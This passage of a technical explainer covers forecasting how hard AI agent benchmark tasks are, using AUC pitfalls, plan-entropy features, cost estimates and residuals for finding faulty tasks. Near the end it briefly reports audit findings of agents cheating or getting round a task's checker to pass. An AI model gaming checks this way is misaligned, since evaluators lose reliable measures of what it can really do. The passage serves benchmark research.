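If the forecaster gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side is zero, and the pair is in the right order whenever the agent that succeeded is the more able one. This is usually true, because strong agents produce most of the successes and weak agents most of the failures.

For example, suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak agent solves two of the same ten. Pairing each of their ten successes with each of their ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 64 pairs the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, and in 4 the reverse happened. In the remaining 32, both results came from the same agent, so the forecasts tie and each pair counts as half. The AUC is (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80, although the forecaster knows nothing about the tasks.

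Krsteski and Meyer measured this effect on their own data by assigning difficulties in four ways.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty | Pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.52 | 0% |
| The same number for all tasks | 0.715 | undefined | 0% |
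| The fitted difficulty of a random task | 0.610 | −0.01 | 50% |

The last column counts a tie as a mistake, so identical forecasts score 0% and a random order scores 50%. Knowing only which benchmark a task comes from gives an AUC of 0.806 and a rank correlation of 0.52. When a test mixes easy benchmarks with hard ones, a forecast can therefore score well on either metric without distinguishing between tasks from the same benchmark.

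Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the opposite problem in monitors, which watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail. In one example, an agent solves one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A monitor that ignores the attempts and predicts each task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90. Among attempts at the same task, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score. More than 99.93% of the pairs of failed and successful attempts in their data involve different tasks or different agents, so how well a monitor ranks one agent's attempts at the same task hardly affects the AUC.

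This second problem does not harm a forecast made before the agent starts, because the forecast's whole aim is to tell hard tasks from easy ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that, with a fixed token budget, using such knowledge to choose which tasks get the tokens worked better than stopping attempts that looked likely to fail. Early stopping helped only when a monitor's AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt.

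### Whether the coding forecasts survive the criticism

The criticism applies to the AUCs that Ge and colleagues report, but much less to their gains over the baseline. The baseline in effect gives every task the same difficulty. Like the forecasts, it accounts for the agents' ability, so the improvement from 0.718 to 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified comes almost entirely from distinguishing harder tasks from easier ones. Each test also covers a single benchmark, so knowing which benchmark a task comes from doesn't help a forecaster.

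A rough calculation converts this gain into a correlation with fitted difficulty. If abilities, difficulties and luck are all normally distributed and half of the attempts succeed, then

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(R / √2)

where R² is the share of the total variation in ability, difficulty and luck that the forecast accounts for. Solving for R² gives 0.23 for the baseline, 0.52 for the forecasts and 0.83 for a Rasch model fitted to all the results. Differences in difficulty therefore make up about 0.60 of the variation, and the features capture 0.29 of it, or nearly half. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

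Their AUC without the hidden tests, the reference solution or the repository is 0.786, which the same calculation converts to a correlation of about 0.5. This figure is fairer to compare with the results of Krsteski and Meyer, who forecast from descriptions.

### Comparing tasks within their own benchmark

To stop differences between benchmarks from inflating their results, Krsteski and Meyer standardise difficulty within each benchmark. They subtract the benchmark's mean from each fitted difficulty b and divide by the standard deviation:

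z = (b − mean) / standard deviation

A task of average difficulty for its benchmark has a z of 0, and a task one standard deviation harder has a z of 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a fitted difficulty of 2.58 becomes a z of 1.46, and −2.35 becomes −0.51. These figures imply a mean fitted difficulty of about −1.07 and a standard deviation of about 2.5.

A forecast of z can help a designer find the hardest tasks in a draft benchmark, but not judge how hard the benchmark is as a whole. To calculate an agent's chance of success on a task, the designer would also need estimates of the agent's ability and of the mean and standard deviation of task difficulty in the benchmark.

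### How predictable a plan is

The most unusual features in the study come from a written plan. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a description of the task, the environment and the actions available, and reasons about the task in up to 4,000 tokens. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then reads the description and the plan. At each token of the plan, it gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how uncertain the small model is at that point:

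H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. Suppose the plan so far reads "Next, run the" and only four words could follow. With natural logarithms, the entropy is as follows.

| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.69 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 |

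A real model chooses from many thousands of tokens. To save computation, Krsteski and Meyer keep the 100 most likely ones and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.

The result is a series of entropies, one for each token of the plan. The features summarise this series by its mean, spread and shape, such as whether entropy rises or falls and how high it is in the last tenth of the series. The mean alone could hide a difficult condition that appears late in a text and raises entropy only briefly. Adding the spread and shape improved forecasts for held-out tasks.

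High entropy doesn't always mean a hard task. Entropy measures the small model's uncertainty about the next token, not whether an agent can do the work. For example, a plan for a simple job could have high entropy because it lists many arbitrary file names.

Krsteski and Meyer compare entropy with two other kinds of feature, the length of the description and an embedding of the plan. Their full set has 217 numbers per task, including the embedding, entropy summaries from five small models, measures of how much those models disagree, and information about the benchmark and the structure of the description.

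### Forecasts for new tasks and new benchmarks

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, both standardised within the benchmark. The predictor is a ridge regression.

| Features | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the plan | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy of the plan, from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
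| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy is the best single kind of feature, but it predicts difficulty only weakly by itself. The full set of features explains about 16% of the variance in the order of held-out tasks and 5% on held-out benchmarks. For comparison, text-based forecasts of exam question difficulty had a median correlation of 0.55 in the review by Peters and colleagues, although differences between school grades inflated some of those results.

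The full set adds several things at once, so the table can't show which produced the increase from 0.193 to 0.399. The additional small models are probably part of the reason. Adding them one at a time improved forecasts for held-out tasks, but results for held-out benchmarks went up and down. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the models share a sensitivity to the wording and format of particular benchmarks, which doesn't help on a new one.

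They also compared ridge regression with other methods, giving each method all the features. Each percentage is the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that the method put in the right order. Guessing would get 50%.

| Method | Held-out tasks | Pairs in order | Held-out benchmarks | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.451 | 68% | 0.295 | 60% |
| Ridge regression | 0.454 | 68% | 0.277 | 60% |
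| Random forest | 0.475 | 68% | 0.130 | 55% |
| XGBoost | 0.453 | 68% | 0.190 | 56% |

A designer using these predictions would therefore correctly pick the harder of two new tasks about two times in three if agents had already run on part of the benchmark, and about three times in five if no agent had attempted any of it. The random forest did best on held-out tasks and worst on held-out benchmarks, probably because it is flexible enough to learn patterns that hold only in the benchmarks it was trained on.

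The ridge results in this second table come from the paper's appendix and are higher than the 0.399 and 0.225 in its main text. The appendix divides the tasks into 10 groups and the main text into 50, but this can hardly explain the gap. With 50 groups, the predictor trains on 98% of the tasks instead of 90%, so the main text's correlation should be slightly higher. The result for held-out benchmarks also differs, though that test doesn't use these groups. Something else in the set-up must have changed, so it is safest to read the correlations as 0.40 to 0.45 for held-out tasks and 0.23 to 0.28 for held-out benchmarks.

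Results also vary widely between benchmarks. The ridge correlations average 0.277 across the held-out benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.259. If they followed a normal distribution, about one benchmark in seven would have a negative correlation, meaning that the forecast ranked its tasks worse than chance. Part of this spread is noise from very small benchmarks, such as Cybench, with 15 tasks in the full collection, and RE-Bench, with five. With five tasks, a useless forecast would typically get a correlation about 0.5 away from zero. But the designer of a new benchmark cannot know in advance whether the forecast will work on it.

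### What a forecast costs

The features take about 40,000 tokens per task, a twenty-fifth of what ten rollouts take, but ten rollouts provide far more information. By the calculation used earlier for Fischer's calculus test, a forecast with a correlation of 0.4 provides only about a third as much information as one maximally informative attempt. The forecast uses about four-tenths as many tokens as one rollout, so it saves almost no tokens for the information it provides.

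The argument for using the forecast has to depend on other savings. The five models used to measure entropy have about eight billion parameters or fewer, so they need much less compute per token than a leading model would. A designer can get a forecast in minutes for a task that would take an agent hours, without a working environment or grader. The savings also grow with the length of the task, because the plan never exceeds 4,000 tokens.

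### Whether writing a plan is already an attempt

A plan for a software repair is clearly not an attempt, because Claude has not opened a file or run a test and so can't find out where the bug is or whether a fix works. The plan is closer to what an experienced engineer might say after reading the bug report.

A MathArena problem, by contrast, requires only reasoning and an answer. One asks how long, on average, a character called Cubey will take to catch a fish in a four-dimensional cube, and 4,000 tokens of reasoning may be enough to solve it. The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam and many LiveCodeBench problems. The forecaster doesn't check whether the plan is right, but a strong model has already solved much of the problem, and the text may show signs of difficulty. On these benchmarks, the forecast is better described as coming before any graded attempt than before any attempt.

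Separate results for the two kinds of benchmark would show how much this matters. If entropy worked well on mathematics and exam questions but poorly on software repairs, the study would be weaker evidence about agentic tasks than its 17 benchmarks suggest.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Messier, the full collection, has 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks and results from 745 agents. Most of the results were already public, but in incompatible formats. Krsteski and colleagues also spent about $10,000 on new runs for six benchmarks in areas such as law, medicine and quantum computing.

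They used the collection to test a simpler forecast that needs no plan and applies ridge regression to an embedding of the task's text. The table gives rank correlations for held-out tasks, with and without standardising difficulty within each benchmark.

| Difficulty to predict | Benchmark's average | Embedding of the instructions | Embedding of the instructions, environment, actions and correct answer |
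|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.508 |
| Standardised | −0.081 | 0.263 | 0.298 |

For raw difficulty, predicting the benchmark's average for every task is nearly as accurate as predicting from the task itself. Most of the embeddings' accuracy therefore comes from identifying which benchmark a task belongs to, and the 0.508 on its own makes the forecast look much better than it is.

Standardising difficulty within each benchmark removes this advantage. Using the benchmark's average as the prediction then scores slightly below zero. The standardised difficulties in a benchmark average zero, so if the withheld tasks are harder than average, the remaining ones must be easier, and their average wrongly predicts that the withheld tasks are easier too.

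The embedding of the instructions reaches 0.263, more than twice the 0.107 that Krsteski and Meyer got from embedding the plan with a closely related model. The comparison is only rough, because the two tests used different sets of tasks and Krsteski and Meyer compressed their embeddings. Still, having Claude write a plan may lose some of the information about difficulty in the original wording. Krsteski and colleagues did not test their version on held-out benchmarks, where embeddings have done badly in other studies.

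Messier also shows how strongly difficulty depends on the grading rule. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, applies between 23 and 194 checks to each task and requires an agent to pass all of them. Only 0.17% of attempts succeeded, although the average attempt passed 29% of its checks. If success had required passing only half of the checks, 30% of attempts would have succeeded. The benchmark's designer chooses this rule before any agent runs, so a forecaster can use it. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass every check 31% of the time on a task with 23 checks, and about 0.005% of the time on a task with 194. Real checks on the same document are not independent, but the number of checks is still worth recording.

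The wider range of tasks also weakens the link between difficulty and human working time. On METR's tasks, Krsteski and colleagues find that each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.23 times as much human time, close to the figure from BRIDGE. But when Krsteski and Meyer predicted human time from fitted difficulty for 1,676 tasks with recorded times, the rank correlation between predicted and recorded times was only 0.42 on held-out tasks.

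### Tasks that are harder or easier than forecast

Krsteski and Meyer propose looking for faulty tasks after agents have run by using the residual, which is the standardised fitted difficulty minus the predicted one. A task that is much harder than predicted may have unfair tests or missing information, while one that is much easier may be familiar to the models from their training data.

They illustrate this with the two tasks from the audit by OpenAI mentioned at the start, both from the Django project.

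| Task | Solve rate | Fitted difficulty (standardised) | Forecast | Residual | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 | The tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for |
| django-11451 | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 | GPT-5.2 could reproduce the fix from memory |

Both residuals have the expected sign, but this is very weak evidence. The forecast was 0.05 for both tasks, almost exactly average, so the residuals show only that agents found one task hard and the other fairly easy, which is already clear from the solve rates. Two random signs would also match the explanations one time in four.

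The two examples' residuals, 1.41 and −0.56, are not unusual either. With a correlation of 0.4 between forecast and fitted difficulty, residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.92. If they are normally distributed, about 6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (some 30 tasks) have a residual above 1.41, and about 27% (some 135 tasks) have one below −0.56. A designer would have to inspect all of these tasks to be sure of finding the two examples.

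The residuals are also harder to explain than the table suggests. GPT-5.2 remembered the parameter missing from django-14725, so familiarity makes that task easier while unfair tests make it harder, and the residual combines both effects. The fix for django-11451 only adds an early exit when the username or password is missing, so agents might solve it often even if they had never seen it. A proper test would calculate residuals for all 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit and check whether they are higher for the 82 faulty ones.

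A more detailed audit, *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), examined 639 tasks written for the third version of Terminal-Bench, including many that its reviewers rejected. For 125 of these tasks, no agent had succeeded without cheating.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution works and no disqualifying fault appeared | 78 |
| The evidence doesn't show whether the task is solvable | 21 |
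| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| At least half of the failures came from infrastructure, such as an environment that didn't start | 8 |
| An agent can pass only by getting round the checker | 4 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks therefore had a serious fault. The true number may be higher, because a working reference solution doesn't prove that the tests accept other valid solutions, and overly narrow tests were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit. Some of these faults are easy to find without a forecast. Running the reference solutions exposes the 14 that don't work, and the logs show that in one task all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work.

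Residuals would not help with these 125 tasks if the designer followed the procedure used for Messier. Before fitting the difficulties, Krsteski and colleagues drop every task on which all the retained attempts had the same result. A task that no agent solves therefore has no fitted difficulty and no residual.
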